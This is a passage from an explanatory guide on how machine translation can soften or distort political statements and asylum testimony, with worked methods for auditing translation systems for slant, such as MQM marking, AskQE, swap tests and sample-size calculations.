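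Comparing translations from two systems catches fewer errors when the systems tend to make the same ones. Suppose each system softens 5 per cent of accusations, and the journalist spots every case in which only one of them does. If the systems fail independently, both will soften the same accusation in 0.25 per cent of cases, or one in 400. If the second system softens half of the accusations that the first one softens, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent, or one in 40. Systems trained on similar texts may well tend to use the same typical phrases. A dedicated translation system and a chatbot are probably a better pair than two chatbots, though they may still fail on the same sentences.

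Whoever checks the translations should read the German first and say how strong it is, because after reading a translation they may begin to find "used force" acceptable. It also helps if they follow the dispute and know which side uses which names. The politician's office can confirm what was said, but it has an interest in the result and might prefer a milder version for readers abroad, so its translation is only a third version to compare.

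If the German speaker confirms "had the protesters gunned down", the newspaper can quote that in English. If the politician's office insists on something weaker, the report can quote her as saying the government had the protesters "niederschießen lassen", and explain that the phrase means having people gunned down but leaves open whether they died. The few readers who know the German words can then judge the translation, and the others can see that the wording is open to dispute.

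If nobody can check the words before the deadline, the journalist can leave out the quotation marks and write that the politician accused the government of violence against protesters. This also softens what she said, so the newsroom should replace it as soon as someone has read the original. But it doesn't claim to be her exact words, and it is easier to strengthen a cautious report later than to withdraw a false quotation.

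The original quotation should also accompany the story. In an account published by Talking Biz News, Reuters says it has half a dozen translations ready moments after drafting the first paragraph of a breaking story. If the English version softens a quotation and the other translations are made from the English, they will all repeat the change. An editor in Paris or Madrid who receives the original German with the story can have it translated directly.

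## Translating asylum testimony

An asylum claim often depends on the applicant's own account, because people who flee persecution seldom have documents that prove it. Officials therefore check whether the account stays the same each time the applicant gives it. Officials who don't speak the applicant's language have to compare translations, which can differ even when the applicant has told the same story each time.

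### From first interview to appeal

A single asylum claim in Britain can involve many translations. Anthony Good, an anthropologist who has written expert reports for asylum appeals, describes the procedure in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures* (2025). An official of the Home Office, the interior ministry, first holds a screening interview to collect personal details. In a longer interview, usually months or years later, an official tests the applicant's story. If the Home Office refuses the claim, it usually alleges in the refusal letter that the story isn't credible. The applicant can usually appeal to a judge, with a written statement that a lawyer helps to draft. At the appeal, a Home Office representative questions the applicant, largely to find contradictions.

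Different interpreters work at different stages of an asylum claim, and Good writes that there are often five or more. Further appeals deal with points of law, and the applicant rarely attends. By then the judges and lawyers are working from an English record, which makes any ambiguity in the original words hard to see.

Machine translation can affect the claim at several points:

| Stage | What needs translating | How machine translation can enter |
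|---|---|---|
| Application and written statement | The applicant's account | The applicant or a helper uses an app |
| Interviews | Questions and answers | Home Office interpreters may not use AI, but other countries' rules may differ |
| Evidence | Arrest warrants, letters, social media posts | The applicant submits a machine translation, or an official uses one to read posts |
| Appeal | The statement, new documents and spoken answers | The lawyer uses an app to prepare, although the court provides an interpreter |

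Cost is one reason people use translation apps to prepare appeals. Durdiyeva, a researcher at the charity Public Law Project, says publicly funded interpreters in British immigration cases are generally available only for hearings. Lawyers have to find their own for meetings with clients.

A language model can also change the account after an interpreter has translated it. Since April 2026, a Home Office tool has summarised interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, Home Office experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Summarising isn't translation,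 but a summary can weaken an accusation even if the interpreter translated it correctly. These figures don't show how many failures involved political meaning.

### How one account becomes two

Two translations can contradict each other even when both are correct. Most of these examples come from Good's work on Tamil cases:

| What the applicant said | One interpreter's English | Another interpreter's English | Apparent contradiction |
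|---|---|---|---|
| *Avani*, a month from mid-August to mid-September | August | September | When the applicant travelled |
| *Kal*, the basic word for both foot and leg | foot | leg | Where the wound was |
| *Annan*, an elder brother or certain older cousins | brother | cousin | Whether a brother joined the rebels |
| The name of a militarised police force | police | army | Who arrested the applicant |

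In one hearing, a Tamil man said he had arrived in Colombo on 21 September 1999. The Home Office representative pointed out that he had said August in his interview. The man agreed that it was August, went back to September, and then said he must have forgotten. Good suggests that two interpreters had translated the Tamil month *Avani* differently. If so, the man was trying to explain a contradiction he hadn't made, and the attempt made him look less reliable.

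A simple calculation shows how quickly such differences add up. Suppose nine in ten interpreters would translate the name of the militarised force as "police" and one in ten as "army". If five interpreters translate it independently, the chance that they all choose the same word is:

0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.59

An applicant who uses the same word every time would therefore seem inconsistent in 41 per cent of cases. If the account contained ten such words, at least one apparent contradiction would be almost certain. The numbers are invented, and real interpreters don't all translate every detail, but the calculation shows why consistency in English is a poor test of honesty.

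A single machine translation system might reduce this problem by using the same English word each time. But in practice, an app may translate the written statement while a human interprets the interview, which adds another version to compare.

### Political opinion as a ground for protection

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. An applicant therefore has to show why someone would persecute them, as well as what happened. In a political case, a translation that softens or omits the applicant's words may remove the basis of the claim.

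Suppose an applicant who was alone at the time says, "The police beat me because I called the president a murderer." These invented translations would each cause a different problem:

| English version | Possible effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The police beat me because I criticised the president. | Softening: the official may underestimate how much the applicant angered the government. |
| The police beat me. | Omission: the political reason is missing, so this could be ordinary police violence. |
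| The police beat me because I threatened the president. | Reframing: an opinion has become a possible crime. |
| The police beat us because we called the president a murderer. | Error: the applicant seems to contradict an earlier account of being alone. |

The version with "us" and "we" keeps the political reason but may lead the official to disbelieve the applicant. The softened and shortened versions can cause a refusal even if the official believes every word, because the account no longer shows serious political persecution. Checking only for contradictions would miss this, since an account can understate the persecution without contradicting itself.

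A harsher translation can also hurt the applicant. If a model turns "fighter" into "terrorist", an official may ask whether the applicant has committed a serious crime, which could exclude them from protection under the Convention.

### What the 2023 reports show

In the best-known case of machine translation harming an asylum claim, an automated tool changed "I" to "we". Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes the case of a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She had said in interviews that she went through a certain event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. A US court rejected her claim because the accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found the error.

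Mirkhail had seen the documents, but hers is one person's account of one case. The article doesn't name the tool or print the Pashto text or the court's decision, so readers can't check how much the pronoun contributed to the refusal. Later commentary, such as an article from the Lowy Institute, cites the case without adding evidence.

A translator with Respond Crisis Translation estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. The network's founder, Ariel Koren, described his estimate to Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The figure is often quoted, but it is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes with no number of cases and no definition of a problem. People may also be more likely to turn to a crisis translator when something has already gone wrong, which would raise the share.

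Rest of World also reports a 40 per cent figure, but it measures something different. Muhammed Yaseen, who works on the network's Afghan team, said he would expect at least 40 per cent of decisions on refugees' applications to be wrong if people relied on machines. His figure is a forecast about decisions, while the one in Context is about past problems with translations. Neither figure means that machine translation has caused 40 per cent of Afghan claims to fail.

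Context also describes a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who can't read or write. In a US detention centre, he filled in his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state, and some sentences had their meaning reversed. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. He spent six months there before his release in May 2020. Simply banning such tools wouldn't be enough to help people like Carlos, who for months had been unable to communicate even with immigration officials.

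Organisations that help refugees disagree about machine translation. The Refugee Translation Project in New York uses only human translators, and its co-founder, Damian Harris-Hernandez, sees little advantage in machine translation for people who know the language. Tarjimly, which connects refugees with volunteer translators, objects to using machine output without human review. Requests for its help with Afghan languages rose fourfold in 2022, so a ban could leave some applicants waiting for help or relying on an app alone.

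These reports describe wrong pronouns, names, dates and sentence meanings. Nobody has shown that the errors favoured a government or its opponents, but the reports do show that an error can harm an applicant even if it has no political slant.

### Current models and less common languages

The 2023 reports are weak evidence of how well current models translate Dari, Pashto, Tigrinya or Haitian Creole, because language models have improved greatly since then. Rest of World reported that tools for Pashto lagged behind those for English and Mandarin. Yaseen found that the tools he tested couldn't translate some Dari words for relatives, or military ranks that can matter in the claims of soldiers who fought alongside US forces. Koren also reported significant problems in Haitian Creole cases, but gave no figures.

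Newer evidence from other languages gives reason for caution. Grok's false accusation against the Maldivian government dates from January 2026, and in tests by the developers of the HaloGuard safety filter, leading models couldn't reliably judge translations into Amharic, a language related to Tigrinya. Neither shows how well a model translates testimony from Tigrinya or Pashto into English.

Before using a model, an organisation could test it on short statements written by speakers of the source language, who would know exactly who was present, who gave an order and how people were related. The writers would check these details in the English translation. If a model made no mistakes in 50 statements, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Even an error rate of 1 per cent per sentence would give a statement of 200 sentences an 87 per cent chance of containing an error.

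### How well human interpreters do

Human interpreters, the alternative to a translation app, are also imperfect. UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), an audit by the UN refugee agency, draws on interviews, files and discussions with staff from late 2024 and early 2025. The auditors found problems with interpreting in half of the interviews they observed, according to the summary in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. Some interpreters summarised answers or had their own exchanges with applicants. The summary doesn't show how often these problems changed the meaning, so the figure can't be compared with a machine's error rate.

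Weak oversight of language services is a long-standing problem. A 2020 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that nobody in the immigration system had both clear responsibility for these services and the authority to improve them. An earlier UNHCR audit, reported by The Herald, found that officials routinely left screening interviews to interpreters, with no formal quality checks.

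Durdiyeva analysed 271 decisions by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the first immigration judge's decision. She cites cases in which interpreting errors or differences of dialect undermined findings on credibility. Courts often acknowledged such errors but left them uncorrected, or expected the applicant to show that the interpreting was wrong. In one case, the Upper Tribunal ruled that a judge had been wrong to expect this of someone who spoke no English. These decisions come from disputed cases, so they can't show how often interpreters make mistakes across all asylum claims.

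Mohammad Shehadeh, a school student in Manchester, gives a more sweeping account, based on conversations with two immigration practitioners, an interpreter and a professional body. One practitioner described an applicant who seemed coherent in one hearing and inconsistent in another, when only the interpreter had changed. Shehadeh writes that interpreters need no accreditation, but the Home Office's *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance (accessible)* (2026) requires the ministry's own interpreters to have a professional registration or a recognised qualification, with rare exceptions. It also sets requirements for outside agencies. Shehadeh's sources may be right that agencies don't always follow such requirements, but four sources are too few to establish how often this happens.

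Older research also found softening by human interpreters. Good describes Sonja Pöllabauer's study of Austrian asylum interviews. In one interview, an applicant answered a repeated question with an irritated "I tell you I don't know the name of the river!" The interpreter told the official only "I don't know the name". In another, the interpreter softened an official's suspicion that an applicant had been learning an invented story from notes. Pöllabauer explains such changes as attempts to prevent embarrassment or conflict, not as support for one side.

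An interpreter told Good about a related difficulty. The interpreter had been improving applicants' grammar, then realised that they might sound much less articulate with another interpreter at the appeal. A well-meant improvement at one stage can therefore damage the applicant's credibility at the next. A language model that turns halting speech into polished English could cause the same problem.

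Unlike a simple app, a human interpreter can stop the interview and say that a word has no exact equivalent. But interpreters don't always know enough about the subject to notice a difficulty. British judges check that an applicant and interpreter understand each other by having the applicant describe the journey to court, but the interpreter may then have to translate an explanation of Marxist ideology, according to a legal guide quoted by Good.

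### The rules now in force

The Home Office said in November 2025 that it didn't use AI or automation for interpreting or translation, but was exploring the technology (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*). Its 2026 code bars interpreters from using any form of AI during an assignment and requires them to translate everything as literally as English allows. In April 2026, the Home Office said it didn't use AI to transcribe asylum interviews (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*).

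The rules for documents are looser. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025) tells applicants to submit English translations, but the translator doesn't need a particular qualification. Officials may ask where a translation came from and how the applicant knows it is accurate. So an applicant can submit a machine translation, but someone who can't read English has no good way to explain how they know it is accurate.

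US immigration regulations require each translated document to come with a signed certificate in which the translator confirms that the translation is accurate and that they are competent to translate. A person could sign this for a machine translation, but would need to know both languages to judge its accuracy. The certificate may not protect someone like Carlos, who used an app to fill in an English form and wasn't submitting a foreign-language document.

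In 2023, EOIR, the agency that runs the US immigration courts, issued guidance calling for interpretation at hearings into the applicant's preferred language and, in many cases, access to translation outside court. EOIR withdrew the guidance in February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *EOIR Acting Director rescinds guidance on language access in immigration court*). The withdrawal removed instructions that applicants could have cited, but it didn't in itself abolish interpretation. In another memo, EOIR describes AI as "not prohibited" in immigration court (Kocher, *AI Comes to Immigration Court*).

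It is unclear how much US officials use translation apps. Rest of World cites a 2019 ProPublica report that immigration officers were told to use Google Translate when vetting asylum applicants' social media accounts. Posts are full of slang and sarcasm, and an applicant may never learn that an official misread one.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, including those that assess the reliability of evidence. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. But the Act exempts some systems that carry out only a preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. Its introductory text gives translating initial documents as an example of such a task.

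This exemption fits asylum testimony poorly. In the Afghan case, the translation came before the judge's assessment, but it apparently created the contradiction that decided the case. A lawyer could argue that such a translation materially influences the outcome, so the exemption shouldn't apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for asylum systems, so lawyers need to check which date applies.

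### Safeguards for testimony

The most important safeguard is to keep the original words, because without them nobody can later tell a changed story from a changed translation. This means keeping the audio that the app or interpreter translated or, for a written statement, the text in the applicant's language, including crossed-out words. The Home Office records its interviews and gives applicants a copy of the audio on request. A recording helps only if someone who knows the language and dialect listens to it, so the lawyer should at least have such a person check the passages that the official doubts.

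Before anyone submits the translation, someone should then interpret the English version aloud to the applicant in her own language. If they read out the original Pashto instead, she will hear her own "I" and approve the statement, while the English still has "we". Translating the English back with the same app isn't a safe substitute, because it can hide the error.

British rules require asylum testimony to be read back to the person who gave it in some situations but not in others. Since November 2024, an English statement for an asylum appeal has needed a signed confirmation that an interpreter read it back if the person making it doesn't understand English. Home Office officials should suspend an interview if the applicant says that nobody read a written statement back in full in a language they understand. But officials read back the interview transcript only in exceptional circumstances,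 and they must refuse requests to play the recording.

Keeping a log of each machine translation makes errors easier to trace. The log should contain the system and version, the date, the languages selected, any instructions given to the system, the unedited output and the name of anyone who corrected it. An official who sees "we" in a translated statement and "I" in an interview would then know to check the original first. The log could also help other applicants, because a lawyer who discovers that a tool confuses Pashto pronouns can look for the same error in every statement it translated.

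The applicant needs a chance to correct the translation before an official decides that the story isn't credible. Officials are already supposed to ask about significant inconsistencies under Home Office guidance, but they don't always do so. In the UNHCR audit, 27 of 60 interviews ended with unresolved doubts about credibility, and in 17 of those cases an official decided the claim without another interview.

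The way officials ask also matters. The Tamil man had a chance to explain his dates, but he didn't know that two interpreters might have translated one month differently. An official should first have someone compare the two statements in the original language. If the originals conflict, the official can read both passages to the applicant in that language and ask what happened. If only the English versions conflict, the official should correct the English record without asking the applicant to explain.

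## Running an audit of a translation system

A German speaker can check a single quotation in a few minutes. To find out whether a system leans towards one side, an auditor needs hundreds of translations, and has to set the rules before seeing any of them. Suppose a broadcaster wants to use a chatbot to translate statements by a foreign government and its opposition into English. The audit would have seven steps:

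1. Define what the translations are for.
2. Draw matched texts from both sides.
3. Fix the model version, the settings and the prompt.
4. Translate every text several times.
5. Add human translations of the same texts.
6. Have bilingual people from both sides mark the changes without knowing who or what produced each translation.
7. Test whether the changes favour one side.

### Choosing the texts

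The texts used in an audit should depend on how the system will be used. A broadcaster should test it on accusations, denials and contested names, because it will quote them. An organisation that helps asylum applicants should use first-person statements, where a wrong pronoun can do more harm than a wrong label. The broadcaster should also write down in advance how much slant would make it reject the system, since any result is easy to explain away afterwards.

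The texts from the two sides have to cover the same topics. Suppose a system softens 20 per cent of passages about violence and 2 per cent of passages about the budget, whoever is speaking:

| | Passages about violence | Passages about the budget | Softened passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 80 | 20 | about 16 |
| Government | 20 | 80 | about 6 |

The system treats both sides alike, but it seems to soften the opposition almost three times as often. The difference would disappear if the audit used 50 passages on each topic from each side.

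When Lerner and Yvon ranked the European Parliament's groups with a Borda count, they could control for topic only roughly. An auditor who selects the texts can match them much more closely, for example by pairing one speech with another, or one accusation of murder with another. The texts should also match in length and original language. To match them for harshness, the auditor can have native speakers of the source language rate the originals before translation.

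Matched texts show whether the system treats similar statements alike, but the effect on the broadcaster's audience also depends on which statements appear in real news. If one side makes most of the harsh accusations, softening both sides' accusations equally helps the other side. The broadcaster therefore also needs to test a random sample of the statements it actually translates, and should report the two results separately.

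A few harsh but non-political texts, such as football fans' insults about a referee, make a useful control. If the system softens those as much as the political ones, it probably has a general preference for milder language.

### Fixing the system and repeating the translations

The auditor should test the service that the broadcaster will use, with its standing instructions, word lists and filters, and record all of these along with the model's exact version and the date. The prompt should be the one staff will use, even if a more careful one would preserve the tone better. The auditor should start a new conversation for each text so that one speech can't influence the translation of the next.

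A model's wording can vary between runs, so translating each text five times lets the auditor distinguish changes that happen every time from those that happen only once. But 300 passages translated five times are still a sample of 300, and an auditor who counts them as 1,500 is more likely to mistake chance differences for real ones.

### Human translations are a comparison, not an answer key

Human translations of the same texts show how much change is normal, but they contain errors too, so a difference between the two versions is not always an error by the machine. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human translations used at WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, which annotators had marked for errors in the same way as the machines' output. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 per cent of the human segments contained at least one error. A human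 translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

Many of these errors are matters of style, so the figures don't mean that most human translations mislead. But because human translations contain errors too, the auditor should mix them in with the machine's and have annotators mark both. It is best to commission new human translations and explicitly ask for faithfulness, since published ones may follow a newspaper's house style and may be in the model's training data.

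### Marking changes with MQM

The usual method for marking errors is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. An annotator who knows both languages highlights each faulty passage, puts it in a category such as mistranslation, omission or register, and rates it as major or minor. A program then adds up the penalties. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the standard weights:

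penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

By this formula, five awkward phrases cost as much as one accusation that has lost its force. MQM also has no place to record whom an error helps. An auditor can fix this by adding two columns. Here are invented marks for "The goverment used force against the rioters", as a translation of the German sentence about the protesters:

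| Marked words | MQM category | Severity | Political change | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used force against | Mistranslation | Major | Softening | Government |
| rioters | Mistranslation | Major | Reframing | Government |
| goverment | Spelling | Minor | None | Neither |

The penalty is 11, which is useful for comparing quality. The test for direction uses only the last column.

MQM's main weakness is that people miss errors and disagree about them. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of human marking on the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between two rounds was 0.51 on which passages contained an error of any kind. For register, the category closest to tone, it was 0.00. Annotators seldom used that category, so the figure is uncertain, but an auditor can't expect people to agree about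 softening without examples and practice.

A second review can catch errors that the first missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed, at Google's request, errors already marked in news translations. When they reviewed their own work, they marked additional errors equal to 30 per cent of the earlier total for Chinese–English and 41 per cent for English–German. When they reviewed someone else's, they added 55 to 59 per cent.

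But reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. The researchers planted false marks, each labelled as a major error, on words that nobody had found fault with. On average, the reviewers left 13 per cent of these unchanged in one language pair and 25 per cent in the other. One person left 79 per cent. An auditor can also plant false marks to find careless annotators. Planting real faults, such as a deleted "not" or a softened verb, lets the auditor measure how many the annotators catch.

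### Who should mark the changes

The broadcaster should recruit at least two annotators who support the government and at least two who support the opposition, because the first group may read "rioters" as a plain description and the second may read it as an insult. No annotator should know whether a translation came from a person or the model. The broadcaster usually can't hide who is speaking, because annotators can tell from the text.

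In a political audit, it is safer to keep disagreements between annotators than to have a third person settle them, as most studies do, because that person may have a side too. The audit can then report two figures: the number of changes that annotators from both sides noticed and agreed on whom they favoured, and the number that only one side noticed. If the changes both sides agreed on mostly favour the government, its supporters can't easily blame biased annotators.

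### What automatic scores, back-translation and AskQE can add

Programs are cheaper than annotators, and each has blind spots that matter for politics.

Automatic quality scores often miss changes of tone, and *REBEAL* shows that they can also miss names. Kim and colleagues left the translations unchanged and put errors into the reference translations. A score should normally fall when the reference names the wrong person, but scores from XCOMET and MetricX, the two strongest metrics tested, rose in 27 and 23 per cent of segments respectively. When the researchers swapped the fewest names, the scores rose in 38 and 30 per cent.

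The chrF score, which counts shared strings of characters, rose in 98 per cent of segments, by 43 points on average. A changed name alone could hardly cause that. GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may have altered more than the names, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a score that changes so little when the reference and the translation name different people will probably also change little when the translation gets a name wrong. Scores can help decide which translations a person should read first, but they are no use for measuring slant.

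Back-translation can reveal missing agents and reversed statements, but it can also restore what the first translation lost, as with the Hebrew word for "terrorist", and this can distort the count of changes. Suppose a system makes 50 changes against the government and 50 against the opposition, and the return translation undoes 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. The auditor would count 20 changes against the government and 40 against the opposition, and would find a slant that doesn't exist. Using a different system for the return translation may reduce the problem.

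Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, build on back-translation with questions and answers, and the tables of answers described earlier came from the same kind of method. Their program works in four steps:

1. One model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a checking program discards those that the sentence contradicts.
2. Another model writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence.
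3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the results.

In symbols:

AskQE = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *D*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of questions, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the answers to question *i* from the source and the back-translation, and *D* measures how similar they are. One choice for *D* is the share of words they have in common. Suppose the source is "The government had the protesters gunned down" and the back-translation is "The government used force against the protesters":

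| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | the government | the government | 1 |
| Against whom? | the protesters | the protesters | 1 |
| What did the government do to them? | had them gunned down | used force against them | 0.25 |

The average score is 0.75. That would count as good, because in a test on medical texts, even translations with no errors above the lowest severity grade averaged only 0.736. Translations with critical errors averaged 0.688, only about 0.05 lower. The answers themselves are far more informative than the average, and the problem is obvious to anyone who reads the last row.

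When Ki and colleagues simulated decisions to accept or reject these medical translations, AskQE's decisions matched those of the professional annotators in 75.75 per cent of cases. The figure was 68.85 per cent for a plain comparison of source and back-translation, and between about 60 and 64 per cent for the other scores. But softening is often a change of intensity, and Ki and colleagues report that AskQE has difficulty with such changes, for example when "small" becomes "very small".

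The method also shares the weakness of back-translation. Ki and colleagues expect a good system to add errors on the way back more often than it hides them, which seems reasonable for medical instructions but less so for contested names. The method can also miss an added comment if none of the questions touches on it. For political texts, an auditor could replace the generated questions with fixed ones about who did what to whom, how certain it is, who claims it, and how brutal it sounds.

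### Models as judges

A language model can also do the MQM marking. Almaghout and colleagues gave four models much the same instructions as human annotators and measured how well their marks agreed with the human ones:

| Type of error | Two rounds of human marking | Gemini 2.5 Flash and humans | Three other models and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.16 |
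| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11–0.16 |

Gemini came close to the humans on major errors but did much worse on minor ones. An annotator might well grade a mildly softened verb as minor. The models also gave wrong positions for at least 80 per cent of the errors they quoted, so the researchers had to search the text for the quoted words. Stronger models than these four exist and may well do better.

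Even a stronger judge may share the leanings of the system it judges, as with the Claude model in Skórski's audit. *We're Cooked!* lists this circularity as a limitation of its study. Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Annotators should finish their own pass before they see any errors marked by a model. Riley and colleagues found that people who started from a model's marks produced better annotations than people who started without them, and took 2 to 12 per cent less time. This works well for assessing general quality, but it is risky for slant, because the model's marks draw attention to some faults and away from others, and people accept some false marks.

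### How two bias detectors fared against people

Some programs claim to detect bias in translations directly. As part of a project called Translation Tangles, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with human judgement in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*. One detector follows rules. It looks for sensitive names that appear only in the machine translation, and for key words that appear in either the machine translation or the reference translation but not both. It raises an alarm if the two translations also differ enough in overall meaning. The other detector uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

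Two people independently labelled each of 1,439 translations as biased or not, without seeing the detectors' results, and a third settled disagreements. They found bias in 313 translations.

| | Rule-based detector | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biased translations it flagged | 313 | 299 |
| Biased translations it missed | 0 | 14 |
| False alarms | 832 | 552 |
| Unbiased translations it passed | 294 | 574 |
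| Share of alarms that were right | 27.3% | 35.1% |

About two-thirds of the translations that Gemini flagged as biased were false positives, as were nearly three-quarters of those that the rules flagged. Gemini was right in about 61 per cent of all cases and the rules in about 42 per cent. A program that labelled every translation unbiased would have been right in 78 per cent, yet it would have detected no bias, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector.

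The rules' perfect record in finding bias is limited evidence that they catch all of it, because of how Sayeedi and colleagues chose the translations for people to check. They took 851 that both detectors had flagged, 294 that only the rules had flagged, and 294 that neither had flagged. People found no bias in the last group, but it is a small sample of the translations that neither detector flagged, and the rest could contain cases that both missed.

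The selection of the labelled sample also makes the rules' alarms look more accurate than they probably were. Gemini also flagged about three-quarters of the alarms in the sample, but just under half of all the alarms the rules raised. People confirmed 35 per cent of the alarms that Gemini also flagged and only 5 per cent of the others. Applying these rates to all the alarms suggests that about 20 per cent were right, compared with 27 per cent in the sample.

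The labels cover cultural, sociocultural, gender, racial, religious and social bias in translations into English, with no category for political bias. An auditor could use such a detector to collect suspicious passages, but most of what it flags would be false positives, so the number of flags would not reliably measure slant.

### Tests that swap one name

A swap test, such as the earlier one with Beijing and Bangkok, needs no human translation. The auditor translates two versions of a sentence that differ in one name, party or country, and compares the rest of the two translations. Software testers have used the idea for years. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (2019) describes an early version that revealed unfair differences in Google Translate.

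A difference between the two translations may have nothing to do with fairness. In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) changed single words in ordinary sentences and compared the grammar of the translations. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, but when they replaced "smart" with "tall", the Chinese meant that the speaker was tall. The system was fragile, and almost any change could cause an error.

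Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Testing of Machine Translation Systems*, therefore added a second swap. They took English news commentary, replaced names with names of another gender or from another country, and used a program to flag pairs whose Chinese translations differed in meaning. For each flagged pair, they then replaced a neutral word. If that changed the translation as much as the new name had, they attributed the problem to poor translation.

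One sentence concerned a promise by "Mildred" to cut spending. When the researchers replaced her name with "Zachary", Google Translate turned a negative statement into a positive one. But changing "additional" to "extra" while keeping Mildred had the same effect, so they discarded the case. Another sentence said that feminism was unlikely to have played any role in President Emily's decision to go to war. The translation was correct for Emily, but changing the name to Lance turned it into a claim that feminism had played a role. Swapping in a synonym while keeping Emily did not cause this error, so the researchers kept the case.

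At one of the thresholds the researchers tried, the program flagged 283 of 36,514 gender pairs from Google Translate, and 211 remained after the second swap. The researchers checked 50 of those by hand, confirmed a difference in meaning in 36, and judged that 32 treated one gender unfairly, so someone still has to read the results after the second swap.

Swap tests have three blind spots in political texts:

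- A system that softens both versions equally passes, however badly it distorts them.
- A program that compares overall meaning may treat "shot" and "gunned down" as the same, so people should compare the pairs.
- Many political sentences make no sense after a swap. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) rejects a sentence about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, because a foreign politician couldn't have done so. A model might also "correct" a claim that it recognises as false.

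The best test sentences are claims that either side could plausibly have made, such as "The party accused the police of beating its supporters", with a real party's name in place of "The party".

An auditor can also keep a phrase the same and change the text around it. In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), He, Meister and Su translated phrases alone and inside longer texts, assuming that each phrase's translation should stay much the same. About 79 per cent of the problems they reported in Google Translate were real errors. Their program looks for words that disappear from the phrase's translation in the longer text, so it can miss words that the system adds there.

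An audit for political slant could place the same quoted accusation in two articles, one from a government newspaper and one from an opposition newspaper. If the system translates a phrase in the quotation as "gunned down" in one article and "used force" in the other, the quotation can't be the reason for the difference.

### How many passages to check

A low error rate per passage can still mean frequent errors per document. In Skórski's audit of English posts translated into Polish, 1.5 per cent contained an error. If the same rate held for the passages of a longer text, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a document of 50 passages would be:

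1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

So just over half of such documents would contain an error. In practice, errors cluster, because a speech full of slang or in a rare dialect causes several at once. Fewer documents would then contain errors, and each affected document would have more of them.

A clean result also proves less than people tend to think. Suppose annotators check 300 randomly chosen passages and find no fault. The highest error rate that fits this result reasonably well is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

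(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of passages gives a quick approximation.) At that rate, about 40 per cent of 50-passage documents would contain an error, and a broadcaster that translates 100,000 passages a year would publish about 1,000 faulty ones.

This bound holds only if the annotators catch everything. If they catch only half of the planted faults, the true rate could be about 2 per cent. Money may then be better spent on more annotators than on more passages.

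### Testing for direction

Quality and direction need separate tests because a good system can be slanted and a bad one balanced. Here are invented results for two systems on the same 500 matched passages:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with changed political meaning | 12 | 60 |
| Changes that favour the government | 11 | 31 |
| Changes that favour the opposition | 1 | 29 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven without any lean | 0.6% | 90% |

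System A would score better on a quality test because it changes far fewer passages, but a test for a consistent political slant would flag only System A. System B poses the greater risk when translating a single witness's testimony, since it is five times as likely to change what she said. Over a year of political coverage, System A may be worse because its lean, though small, is steady. Averaging the two test results would hide both problems.

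The test for direction works like tossing a coin. Suppose the annotators from both sides agree on 40 changes in total, and 28 of them favour the government. If each change were equally likely to help either side, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be:

2 × Σₖ₌₂₈⁴⁰ C(40, *k*) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017

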